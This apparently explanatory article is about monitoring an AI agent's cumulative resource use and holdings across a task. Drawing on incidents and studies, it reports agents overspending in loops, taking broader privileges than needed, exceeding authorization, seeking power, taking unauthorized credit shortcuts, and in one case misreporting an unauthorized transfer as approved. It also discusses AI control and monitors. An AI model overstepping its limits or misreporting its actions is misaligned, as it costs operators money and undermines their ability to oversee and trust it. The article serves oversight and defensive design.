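# Monitoring an AI agent's cumulative resource footprint over a whole task

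## What an agent's cumulative footprint is

An AI agent is software that carries out a task by taking actions, rather than only replying in text as a chatbot does. It may run programs, send email, rent servers or pay for things. Its cumulative footprint is everything it has used up so far in the task, plus everything it has acquired and still holds. People who deploy agents have reason to monitor this total, because an agent can take a long series of steps that each look acceptable and still use or hold more than anyone intended.

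### How an agent works

An agent is built around a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. Ordinary software around the model turns some of that text into actions. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just language models using tools in a loop. A tool is any function that the surrounding software lets the model call, such as a web search, a command on a computer, or a payment.

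In the loop, the model receives the task and requests a tool call. The software runs the tool and returns the result, which the model uses to make its next request. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call, which ends the run. Anthropic's developer documentation gives a small example in which an agent is asked to fix failing software tests. On the first turn, the agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It then reads the two relevant files, edits one of them and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth turn, it reports the fix. Larger tasks can involve dozens of tool calls.

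Nobody writes out this sequence in advance. The Anthropic guide recommends agents for open-ended problems, where developers cannot predict how many steps the work will take. This also makes resource use hard to predict, which causes most of the difficulty in monitoring it.

### Mandate and trajectory

The mandate is the task a person gives an agent, with any limits the person states or plainly implies. Implied limits matter as much as stated ones. If someone asks an agent to book a flight to a meeting in Oslo, the request implies one seat, and an agent that buys three to be safe has exceeded that limit.

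The trajectory is the ordered record of everything the agent does on one mandate, from first step to last. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) gives the idea a compact notation. After t interactions the trajectory is

τₜ = ((a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₜ, oₜ)),

where aᵢ is the action at step i and oᵢ is the observation that came back, such as a receipt or an error message. The trajectory starts empty, each interaction adds one pair, and the agent selects its next action on the basis of the task and the trajectory so far.

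A long-running agent may work from less than the full trajectory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and when a session approaches that limit, Anthropic's software replaces the older history with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the session may be lost. The summary could omit a spending limit from the first message or the details of a purchase made on the first day. Because the agent's memory is not a reliable record of the totals, a monitor needs a ledger, a record of resource events and running totals that is outside the agent's control.

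### What the agent uses up and what it keeps

Money and computation are the familiar part of a footprint. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, set out a budget with a separate line for each resource: tokens (the small units of text that a model processes, and by which providers usually bill), calls to outside services, rounds of work, web searches, computing time and dollars. Their sample figures include 100,000 tokens, 50 calls and $5. If cᵢ(t) is the amount of resource i that the agent has consumed by time t, and bᵢ is the budget for it, the agent stays within bounds as long as

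cᵢ(t) ≤ bᵢ for every i.

Because consumption accumulates, each cᵢ can rise or stay level but never fall.

That scheme leaves out the accounts, credentials, permissions, running machines and subscriptions that the agent acquires and keeps. Getting these used to require a person at a sign-up page, but now it often doesn't. In April 2026 Cloudflare (2026), a company that hosts and protects websites, announced that agents could open an account with it, start a paid subscription, register a domain name and obtain an API token, a secret string that lets software act on the account. A person must accept the terms of service and may have to grant permission or add a payment method, but the agent can do the rest. In the company's demonstration, the agent starts with no Cloudflare account and finishes with an account, a token, a domain and a live application.

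A monitor that counted only money would record the domain, which has a price, but could miss the token, which may cost nothing. The token may be the more consequential acquisition, because whoever holds it can change what runs on the account.

Holdings also follow a different arithmetic, since an agent can give them back. For each type of holding j,

hⱼ(t) = units of j acquired by time t − units of j released by time t,

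and the footprint at time t is the pair of lists, c(t) and h(t). Suppose an agent starts ten servers and later shuts down nine. Its holdings stand at one server, while its consumption still includes the hours that all ten ran. A reading taken only at the end would show the single server and the bill, with no sign that the agent once controlled ten machines. That is one reason to compute the footprint throughout the trajectory.

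Many events add to both lists at once:

| Event | What it uses up | What the agent still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Calling the model | Tokens, and the money they cost | Nothing |
| Registering a domain | The registration fee | The domain, until the registration lapses |
| Obtaining an API token | Little or nothing | The power to act on an account, until the token expires or someone revokes it |
| Starting a rented server | Money for as long as it runs | A running machine, until someone shuts it down |
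| Starting a subscription | The first charge, then one each period | The service and the duty to pay, until someone cancels |

Servers and subscriptions are standing commitments, which are costs or obligations that continue after the step that created them. An agent that takes out a $20 monthly subscription performs one action and adds $20 to the total. If nobody cancels, the total reaches $120 with the sixth monthly charge, even if the agent has done nothing further or is no longer running.

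### Gates, monitors and caps

A per-step gate checks one proposed action, with only that action as its input, and allows it, blocks it or refers it to someone else, usually a person, for a decision. Developers who build on Anthropic's software can attach a hook, which is their own code that runs before a tool call and can reject it. If the hook rejects the call, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Such gates are close to standard advice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the outcome of an international meeting with more than 100 contributors, lists approval gates for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions among its example practices for agents.

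A trajectory-level monitor keeps totals across steps and judges the footprint as a whole. It differs from a gate because it has memory. The same hook would do part of this job if its code also kept a running sum and tested it. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) suggests that, besides money, such a monitor could track trends in the privilege level of the tools an agent uses, the number of data sources it touches, how often it reads sensitive data, and the share of its actions that need elevated permissions. In one of the paper's examples, an agent lists a set of records through many small, authorized queries, although nobody meant to authorize the full listing.

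The simplest way to use a running total is to set a cap that the agent may not exceed. Anthropic's software offers caps on the number of turns and on dollars spent on the model, and the dollar cap includes spending by any subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts. In the Cloudflare arrangement, Stripe, which handles the billing, sets a default limit of $100 a month on what an agent can spend with any one provider. Because that limit applies to each provider separately, an agent with paid services at three providers could spend $300 a month without exceeding it.

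Because a cap doesn't show how much a task should take, a monitor also needs the expected footprint. This is the range of resource use and acquisition that a task of this kind plausibly requires. Suppose a traveller allows an agent $1,000 for a trip that ordinarily costs about $300. If the agent spends $700, it is well within the cap but well above the expected footprint, and the traveller would probably want to know. The expected footprint also covers things that few people would think to cap, such as the number of API tokens an agent creates.

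Overreach is using or acquiring more than the mandate authorizes or needs, whatever the cause. The first hazard in the Singapore report's table of agent risks is similar, covering agents that acquire or exercise capabilities beyond what the task requires. The report's remedy is least privilege, an old principle of computer security. Its version limits an agent to the minimum necessary for its current task and adjusts that minimum as the task changes. The principle is sound, but somebody has to know what the task requires to apply it, and nobody has written that down for an open-ended mandate.

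A software fault, a misread instruction and a deliberate grab for resources can all leave the same footprint, and a monitor that measures footprints can raise an alarm without first identifying the cause.

### Why acquisition can be useful to an agent

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. His example, in the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot built only to play chess. Even this robot has a reason to get more time, energy and matter, because they would help with almost any goal, including chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general version, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some intermediate aims, including acquiring resources, raise the chance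 of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

An open-ended goal fits the argument best, because it has no point at which more resources plainly stop helping. But Bostrom thought that even a modest goal might not be safe. He imagined an agent whose goal was to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could keep gathering resources to check and recheck the count, as long as acquiring them had no relevant drawback for the agent and no other action promised more. Bostrom allowed that an agent may not find resources worth acquiring when they are hard to acquire. An agent that can open an account with one command, on someone else's card, seems to have less reason to hold back, unless its instructions or training make it weigh the expense.

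How far the thesis holds is in dispute. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to examine an agent whose desires are picked at random. Gallow found some biases, including one towards choices that leave less to chance, but saw no reason to think it more likely than not that such an agent would choose to acquire resources. A defender of the thesis can reply that acquiring resources is useful because of what it makes possible later, and that Gallow's models contain no actions of that kind. The evidence from present-day agents is also mixed. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) found that agents took instrumentally useful shortcuts in 5.1% of test runs, and that some of these were attempts to acquire resources. The argument seems strong enough to justify looking for unneeded acquisition, but much too weak to predict what a given agent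 will do.

It also bears on who should monitor the agent. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) notes that the idea of a trusted monitor comes from research on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they might work against their operators. A trusted monitor is plain code, or a model, that the operators have reason to believe will not side with the agent it watches.

### The workshop mandate

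In an invented example, the organizer of a 200-person workshop gives an agent a mandate to set up a registration site and run it for six weeks, spending at most $400. The only per-step gate holds any single charge above $100 until the organizer approves it.

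## How agents come to spend or acquire too much

The workshop agent could exceed its $400 budget through ordinary faults. It might retry a failing step all night, or rent servers that can handle a million visitors when only 200 people will register. It might also take wider access to an account than it needs, gather resources because they seem useful, or do paid work for a stranger. A monitor has to cover all of these, and there is now some evidence about each.

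Outside attackers cause only some of the damage that agents do. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a security vendor's review of more than 7,200 publicly reported incidents, lists 344 verified cases of agents damaging organizations between September 2023 and May 2026. No outside attacker took part in 188 of them, a little over half. That proportion is a rough guide at best, because organizations don't publicize every failure and Cyera has a commercial interest in the subject.

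### The DN42 network scan

*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes, from the members' side, an agent's attempt to join DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practise with the technology that runs the internet's backbone. On 9 May 2026 the agent opened a request and wrote that its user wanted it to join the network and build an index of it. It had until the following week, when its key to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, would expire. Its instructions barred it from writing code in repositories, so it asked an administrator to do the registration. The members pointed it to the registration guide and told it to ask its owner for permission.

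By community estimates, indexing the hobby network DN42 needed only one small rented server of the kind most members run, at $5 a month. But the operator had given the agent full access to an AWS account, and the agent planned to scan at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case a machine failed. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent chose five servers, each with 48 virtual processors and 22.5 gigabits per second of bandwidth. It also added load balancers, which spread traffic across machines. One of those servers had enough bandwidth for the planned scan, and the five together had more than five times the bandwidth it required.

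The agent then applied its deployment template repeatedly, which duplicated the whole set of machines. The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later agreed to take $1,894 instead.

The choice of servers was poor judgement of scale, which anyone who read the plan could have seen before the bill grew. The agent also redeployed in a loop. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, attributes most of the cost to this loop and says it began when the agent hit errors during deployment. But Cross mistakes Lan Tian for the operator, so it is uncertain how much of the cost came from each fault. DN42 members may also have added to the bill, since Lan Tian describes efforts to mislead the agent and waste its AWS traffic.

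The operator had set no cost ceiling, but the task implied one, because hardly anyone would pay thousands of dollars to index a hobby network. According to chat logs that InfoQ cites, the operator later concluded that they would need a better agent next time. A better agent might have rented one small server, but it would have had the same unlimited access, so the size of the bill would still have depended entirely on its judgement.

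### Loops

A loop can run up costs much faster than that. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) recounts a case from a report by Google Cloud and Mandiant, a security firm. A financial company had an agent working on anomalies in its accounting ledger. The tool the agent called to format a record failed because the record contained a corrupted null, a marker for an empty value. Nobody had attacked the agent, but it kept trying to force a correction. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 calls to paid services, which cost about $50,000.

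Those figures work out to more than four calls a second, at an average of a little over $3 each. Anyone who checked the account daily, or even hourly, would have found the money already gone. The agent also disrupted live transactions, because it had permission to write to the company's billing databases. Churchill points out that the job required it to read the ledger and, at most, propose changes.

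Agents are prone to loops because a run ends only when the model stops requesting tools, and a model that retries after every failure never stops. Churchill argues that an agent should stop and call a person when it meets an error it can't resolve, and that a spending cap should halt it if it doesn't. Some retrying is sensible, though, since many faults clear by themselves within seconds. The second attempt at an unreliable service looks the same whether the agent will succeed on the third or make 15,000 more, so a running count is needed to tell the two cases apart.

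### Broader access than the task needs

An agent can also overreach without spending anything, by choosing a more powerful tool than the job requires. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *FORTIS* using skills, which are written instructions that describe a kind of task, its permitted scope and the tools that suit it. They ranked skills and tools on five levels of privilege, from looking at data to bulk or administrative control, and hid the ranks from the models.

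In the skill test, a model read a request about email, online shopping or files, along with short descriptions of 20 skills, and named the one it would use. In the tool test, it received the full document for one skill and a list of more than 50 tools, and named the tools it would use. Li and colleagues compared each answer with the least privileged option that would do the job.

Ten models failed the skill test 35.5% to 52.7% of the time and the tool test 45.2% to 66.6% of the time. In most failures, the model chose an option with too much privilege, although some models, especially GPT-5.4, often gave no usable answer on the tool test. Models failed the skill test only 3.3% to 16.7% of the time when the request made the necessary level of access fairly clear. Failures on the tool test rose to between 75.0% and 97.8% when a broader tool required fewer details from the model than a narrow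 one.

The scoring is strict, since one tool outside the minimum set fails the whole answer. The models also named tools without running them, so the rates show a tendency to choose excess access more than the amount of it. But convenience seems likely to have a similar influence in real work, where one broad permission is often easier to get than four narrow ones.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested agents in 544 scenarios, letting them act for up to five turns. Each scenario offered three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones. Any of the six could complete the task, but the low-privilege tools returned temporary faults such as connection errors. Six of the eleven models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios while a suitable low-privilege tool was still untried. Three did so in fewer than 10%.

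Failures drove much of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool first in only 5 scenarios, but turned to one in 13 more after trying one low-privilege tool, and in another 35 after trying two. Trying something different after two connection errors is defensible, but the agent still gains access just as broad as if it had chosen the high-privilege tool first. Yang and colleagues found that further training makes such choices much rarer, but an operator can't assume that a given agent has had that training.

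Excess access is one way an agent can go beyond what the user authorized. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed 44 documented cases into AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks. Each task specifies the instruction, what counts as finishing, and one or more actions that would exceed the instruction. Those actions are technically possible, but an agent can finish without them. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three kinds of agent software, which produced 6,864 trajectories. A model then judged whether the specified excess actions had occurred, and agreed with a human reviewer on 97 of 100 sampled trajectories.

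Agents overstepped in 19.2% of trajectories, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and software. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under planted malicious instructions (17.6%). Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often (14.0%) than those that didn't (21.6%), though asking may not be the cause.

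In one of these runs, a small request led to wide access. A user asked for a quarterly target figure that was in the agent's workspace. The agent, running on Gemini 3.8 Flash, listed the computer's running processes, searched directories outside the workspace, read a private finance file there, and ran out of steps.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorization in one of them. This overstates the risk in everyday use, because every task in the study is based on a real case of an agent overstepping. Many of the forbidden actions would also add little to an agent's resource footprint. An agent that posts an unauthorized reply to a forum, for example, exceeds its authorization but acquires nothing and uses almost no resources.

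### Pursuit of power or resources

Omohundro and Bostrom were concerned with deliberate power-seeking, which is less innocent than a careless choice of tool. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) looked for this behavior in seven models that acted as administrators of a Linux computer. In each run, the agent was given ten tasks in a row, such as setting up a login service, which it could complete without gaining extra power. A model judge read the full record of commands and stated reasoning, and flagged actions that went beyond the task in any of five ways: self-preservation, greater autonomy, resource acquisition, changes to the environment, or concealment.

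The judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, or 1.82%. Human reviewers upheld 40 of the flags, lowering the rate to 1.43%. For resource acquisition alone, the average before human review was 0.87%. The judge could spot the behaviour, since it flagged all 40 runs in which Azarm and colleagues told a model outright to seek power. In half of its runs, each model was also warned that too many failed tests would lead to its termination. The warning didn't raise the overall rate, which was 1.00% with the threat alone and 2.00% with no added pressure.

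These rates may be too low for the purposes of a footprint monitor. Azarm and colleagues tuned the judge to ignore unneeded administrator rights where using them is standard practice, and the reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks that the judge had passed. Agents that took 16 to 20 turns sought power in 8.7% of cases, compared with 1.0% for those that finished within five. The cause is unclear, because tasks that take more turns tend to be harder and also give an agent more chances to overstep. A six-week mandate would involve both difficult work and many such chances.

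Some apparent power-seeking was confusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the names of queued tasks, and after finishing one task it sometimes started the next without being asked, guessing what that task required. Azarm and colleagues regard this as a failure of capability, but it would still use resources that nobody had authorized for that purpose.

The 5.1% figure from Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues comes from seven workplace tasks they wrote, each with an official procedure and a shortcut around it. In one task, a cloud service was short of budget, and the agent could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it could submit a computing job through a more powerful account under someone else's allocation. Ten models each attempted eight versions of every task three times. They took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, including some in which the rules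 allowed it.

The differences between versions are more informative than the average. Agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the official route was open and the rules forbade the shortcut. This rose to 37 of 210 when Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the official route. Telling the agent that the task was critical had no effect. When the rules permitted the shortcut, agents took it much less often if it didn't help with the task.

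The agents appear to take resources in order to finish a job, with little sign that they seek resources for their own sake. In the records of individual runs, the agent tried the official route first in 74 of the 83 clearest cases. When GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short, it moved exactly 500 from another team. GPT-5.5 faced the same obstacle, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

Agents sometimes reported such transfers inaccurately, and possibly dishonestly. Gemini 3 Flash described one unauthorized transfer as approved by finance. This is another reason the agent should not control the ledger.

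Much of the overreach described so far followed failure or obstruction. This was true of the DN42 redeployments and the accounting agent's retries, and in two of the experiments it led agents to use stronger tools or other people's credits. A monitor could therefore check the totals more closely after a step fails. Giving agents an acceptable alternative may also help. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues added an approved way to report the obstacle in a small follow-up with two Gemini models, shortcuts fell from 13 of 18 runs to 4.

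### Outsiders who put the agent's resources to use

A software project might let an agent use its processors to test official code, and a stranger might persuade the agent to use them to train the stranger's own model. The project would pay for the work, even though the stranger never obtained a password or key. *Beyond Direct Access* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this resource hijacking and tests it with ResourceHijackBench, a set of 900 prompts covering computing power, budgets, credentials, private information and other resources, all in simulated environments.

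Across four different models, outsiders got the agent to use the resource for their purposes in 70.0% to 89.6% of runs. When they asked for the resource itself, or for the means to control it, they succeeded in only 3.4% to 7.6%. The models seem to have learned to refuse to hand over a resource much better than they have learned to check whose purposes it is serving. Every prompt was an attack, so the rates measure how susceptible the agents were, not how often outsiders attempt such attacks.

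This cause is hard for a monitor to detect, because the agent's normal work may also consist of running jobs on a processor. The clearest sign may be computing time beyond what the owner's tasks require, but if the outsider's job is small, the excess could be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

Thieves can also run up charges without going through the agent. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and then was charged $14,000 for a single day. Attackers had taken access keys from one of its servers and used them to run AI models. The agency had used those keys to experiment with a chatbot that needed only one model, but the keys gave access to every model on the service. A ledger of the agent's own actions would have missed this spending, which appeared only on the account's bill.

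### Why the measured rates differ

The same model can look restrained or reckless, depending on the temptation and on what the researchers counted, so rates that run from under 2% to nearly 90% don't simply reflect better and worse models. Three of these studies tested GPT-5.5. It took no shortcuts in 168 runs in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' study, failed 51.2% of the skill choices that Li and colleagues set, and did an outsider's work in 89.6% of runs in Zeng and colleagues' study.

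| Study | What the agent faced | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azarm and colleagues | Administrative tasks that needed no extra power | Power-seeking, as a model judge saw it | 1.82% of tasks |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | A useful shortcut, sometimes the only way to finish | Taking the shortcut | 5.1% of runs |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tasks modelled on known cases of overstepping | Any action from a short list written in advance | 19.2% of trajectories |
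| Yang and colleagues | Low-privilege tools that failed temporarily | Using a stronger tool too early | Under 10% to 64.9%, by model |
| Li and colleagues | Narrow and broad options side by side | Choosing more privilege than necessary, or giving no usable answer | 35.5% to 66.6%, by model and test |
| Zeng and colleagues | An outsider's request for work | Using the resource for the outsider | 70.0% to 89.6%, by model |

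The lowest rate comes from a test that counted only fairly conspicuous actions the agent had no need to take. Rates are higher where a single unnecessary tool is enough to count, where the proper route fails, or where an adversary tries to induce the behaviour. In all of these studies the researchers deliberately gave the agent an opportunity to overreach, so none of the percentages measures how likely an agent is to overreach on an ordinary task.

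The studies are also mostly about single choices. Li and colleagues scored one answer at a time, and Yang and colleagues looked for the first use of a stronger tool. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Zeng and colleagues examined whole runs, but only to check whether a particular event had happened. Under such scoring, an agent that moved 50,000 credits would get the same mark as one that moved 500, and an agent that made a thousand individually proper purchases would pass.

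Azarm and colleagues came closest to measuring a footprint, because their judge compared the full record with what the task required. But the published results only count flagged tasks and don't give amounts. Most of the runs were also brief. The Zhang and Zeng teams both stopped the agent after five minutes, which left little time for a total to build up.

The evidence about totals comes from incidents. In the DN42 and accounting cases, the damage came from the accumulated total, which reached thousands of dollars within a day in one case and tens of thousands within an hour in the other. Nobody has counted the agents that did similar work without trouble, so the incidents can't be used to calculate a rate. A team that wants to know how often its agents exceed their expected footprint will have to measure that on its own mandates.

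## Why checking each step is not enough

If the workshop agent makes five charges of $90, each one passes the organizer's $100 gate, but together they come to $450 against a budget of $400. The gate works as designed, but it can't catch the overrun because it has no access to the running total, which is already $360 when the agent proposes the fifth charge.

Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, make the same point with a purchasing agent that needs approval for any purchase above $100 and may spend no more than $250 a day. The agent makes three purchases of $90, each of which satisfies the $100 rule, but together they cost $270. Kurady and colleagues conclude that a check on one step, however accurate, cannot evaluate a property that the step alone does not determine.

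### The argument in general form

Let a be a proposed action and h the history before it. Let P(h, a) be 1 if taking the action would break the policy, and 0 if not. A per-step gate computes some function g(a), with no h in it. Now suppose that two histories, h and h′, exist for which

P(h, a) = 0 and P(h′, a) = 1.

Since g(a) has only one value, it must be wrong for one of the two histories. In the purchasing case, a is a $90 purchase, h is a day with nothing spent, and h′ is a day with $180 spent. The gate can either allow every $90 purchase, so the agent overspends on the third, or block them all, so the company loses two purchases that its rules permit. A better model inside the gate doesn't help, because its input doesn't include how much the agent has already spent that day.

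Tightening the limit doesn't help much either. With a limit of L on each purchase, n purchases can cost up to nL. Keeping the day under $250 therefore requires a limit of $250/n, but nobody knows n in advance for an open-ended task. Keeping the accounting agent's 15,000 calls to $500 would have required a per-call limit of about three cents, which would probably have blocked the agent's ordinary work too.

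The argument applies to data as well as money. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to read a company's confidential inventory and to upload a harmless status report to an outside website. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory over the report file, and runs the upload command again. A monitor has to allow the first upload and block the second, although the two commands are identical. The paper's monitor, also called Tether, can do this because it labels each file's sensitivity and updates the labels as data moves.

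This can happen without an attacker. Lotfi and Karim (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, imagine an agent that manages a mobile network and moves capacity away from the emergency services a little at a time. Each change passes its own check, but the network ends up failing to meet a required recovery time. Lotfi and Karim go too far in describing existing runtime guards as stateless (keeping no memory between actions), because Sistla and colleagues list commercial monitors that keep a history of events.

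### Four kinds of violation and their repairs

Kurady and colleagues use the term "compositional policy violation" for an execution that breaks a policy even though every step satisfies the rule that applies to it. They divide these violations into four classes by what the checks lack, because each class needs a different fix.

The purchasing agent is an example of a *cumulative sum violation*, in which nobody checks the total. The fix is to keep a running total and check it. The total can also combine different quantities. A loan application might pass separate limits on income, amount and debt even though its combined risk score, which no step computes, is too high.

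In *threshold laundering*, the right check runs too early. For example, an insurer's policy requires a manager to review any account with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years. The first document shows $210,000, so the account passes. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, bringing the total to $285,000, but the software still quotes a price without a manager's review. The insurer can fix this by repeating the check on the final figure before it commits itself. Similarly, an agent could get a hosting plan through a budget check and then add paid extras.

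Kurady and colleagues accept that running the check last works for a single quantity, but a workflow may settle several quantities at different steps, and then no single point is late enough for all of them. A final check also comes too late for an agent on a six-week mandate, which spends money throughout and has spent most of it by the last step.

*Authority creep* affects the number that determines who must approve a decision. In another insurance example, an account with three or more material exceptions has to go to someone with more authority. The software finds four. One step resolves an address mismatch, another removes a loss as a duplicate, and another classes a difference in floor area as immaterial. The routing step receives a count of one and does not escalate the account. The fix is to recount from the raw evidence using the policy's own definitions. Similarly, a footprint monitor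 would count accounts and servers from original records instead of relying on the agent's tally, which might leave out the ones it considers temporary.

The example is less convincing than the definition. Kurady and colleagues exempt the correction of plain errors, and two of the three removals look like corrections. Those two removals alone would bring the count down to two, which is below the threshold.

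In *context collapse*, a reviewer decides from a summary of a summary. Suppose a submission to an underwriter contains five facts that together call for a closer look. Three successive summaries each drop one or two of them, and the underwriter approves a file that contains only one of the five. Each summary is faithful to the version before it, so a check on any single summary passes. The fix is to keep the original submission and redo the decision from it. Agents that replace old history with summaries can fail the same way, so a monitor should work from the mandate as the person wrote it.

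Kurady and colleagues constructed all of these cases and ran no experiment. The basic argument doesn't need one, but we don't yet know how often each class occurs or how well the repairs work.

### How banking rules treat split transactions

Bank regulators faced this problem long before AI agents existed. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and if the rule applied only to single transactions, a customer could avoid a report by splitting the money. eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, from the US government's online code of regulations, therefore requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000, in or out, in one business day. This applies across all the bank's domestic branches. The default per-provider limit in the Cloudflare arrangement has no such rule.

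The duty to combine transactions does not depend on why the customer split them. Intent matters only under a separate rule, eCFR's *§ 1010.314 Structured transactions*, which prohibits structuring transactions to evade a report. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the guidance that US bank examiners use, gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday. The bank should not assume structuring, but it may need to look into the customer's history and the nature of the deposits.

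A footprint monitor can follow the same order, raising an alarm based on the total before anyone looks into the cause. The two deposits also show a weakness of daily totals. On a single day they would have come to $19,800 and required a report, but two days apart they are not added together. A monitor that resets its total every night would similarly miss resource use spread over several days, so it should also keep a total for the whole trajectory.

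The parallel is inexact because passing $10,000 only requires the bank to file a report, whereas an agent's operator may want to stop the spending.

### Giving the gate a running total

The obvious objection is that a gate could simply read the running total. It can, and Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, sets out how. Ray's example is a payments assistant that must not send any one recipient more than a fixed amount in a day. Let s be the amount already sent to that recipient today, v the proposed transfer and c the cap. The gate allows the transfer if

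s + v ≤ c

and then adds v to s. The same rule, applied to the purchasing agent's daily spending, would block the third $90 purchase, because 180 + 90 is more than 250, but would allow one of $70.

This is a good design for a cap, but it doesn't show that checking each step alone is enough. The check works because it takes s as an input, which makes it a trajectory-level monitor that acts where a per-step gate would. Somebody still has to keep s accurate and out of the agent's control, decide which charges belong in it, and choose c.

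A gate that checks each action before it runs cannot enforce every rule, even if it remembers all past actions perfectly. Ray proves that no check before execution can enforce the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. The gate can't reverse a payment that has gone through, and if it blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have confirmed. Many rules about the resources an agent holds have the same form, such as a rule that it must eventually shut down every server it starts. An agent breaks that rule by doing nothing, so a check that runs only when the agent proposes an action may not run again after the server starts. A monitor that also runs on a timer can detect that the server is still running.

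In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) call a partial record valid if the agent could still finish in a way that complies with the policy. A first deviation is an action that makes a valid record invalid. They prove that an ideal checker, which always judges correctly and can block whatever it rejects, keeps every record valid if and only if it runs before every first deviation that could occur.

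A check that runs only on certain actions is enough only if those actions include every possible first deviation. A later check can't make up for a missed one, even if it uses the full history, because once the agent has no compliant way to finish, further steps won't create one.

Suppose the workshop agent's gate reads the full ledger but runs only on payments. The gate can keep one-off purchases within $400, but it won't run when the agent creates a free API token with power over the whole account. The theorem doesn't cover subscription renewals, because it assumes that only the agent's own actions can break the policy. A renewal can push the total past $400 while the agent does nothing.

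Kang and colleagues also tested the idea on simulated customer service. PolicyGuide turns a company's policy into a map of required steps, and a separate model checks the agent's place on the map before the agent answers each customer message. They compared it with a guard that reads the whole conversation but runs only when the agent tries to change a record. They measured the share of tasks that the agent, GPT-5.4, completed correctly in all four attempts.

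On telecom tasks, the agent scored 19.3% alone, 20.2% with the guard and 61.4% with PolicyGuide. The guard and PolicyGuide scored close to each other on airline tasks (58.0% and 62.0%) and retail tasks (60.5% and 61.4%), and neither difference was statistically clear. This pattern fits the theorem, because just over half of the requirements in the telecom policy depend on the order of steps, compared with fewer than 5% in the airline and retail policies.

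The experiment doesn't test the theorem in isolation, though, because PolicyGuide also helps the agent finish by telling it what to do next. Its blocking is also weak. It intercepts an unauthorized change the first time, but an agent that ignores the advice and immediately repeats the change can get through.

### Where per-step gates work better

A per-step gate is still the better tool against a single irreversible act, such as deleting a database or sending money to a stranger. A monitor that reads the record afterwards can report the loss but can't prevent it. The gate needs no history, so it also works when the ledger is incomplete. In the accounting case, a gate that blocked changes to the billing databases could have protected live transactions from the first attempt onward, but it would not have stopped the paid calls.

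Strict gates can reduce how much work an agent completes. Ray ran a small agent through 949 test episodes with planted malicious instructions. When another small model acted as the gate, successful attacks fell from 45 to 4. But the gate blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

Tether checks a command's effects before allowing them, as a gate does, and keeps track of earlier steps, as a monitor does. It runs each command on a disposable copy of the file system and holds back outgoing network requests. It then lets the effects through only if the policy permits them given the current labels. In tests by Sistla and colleagues on two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and raised false alarms on 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. The scope excluded attacks that break no rule about how data moves and activity that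 Tether can't trace in detail, such as database queries.

### Removing the history from a monitor

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on the value of memory. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Malicious instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, but sending the file would break the user's restriction.

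The Cumulative Consent Ledger is a system that records the calls the agent actually makes and ignores the agent's descriptions of them. It tracks which files came from which sources, who has access to what, and who has received what. Before an action with outside consequences, it compares the combined effect of that action and the earlier calls with the user's restriction. It then returns "allowed", "violation", or, if the evidence is incomplete, "unknown".

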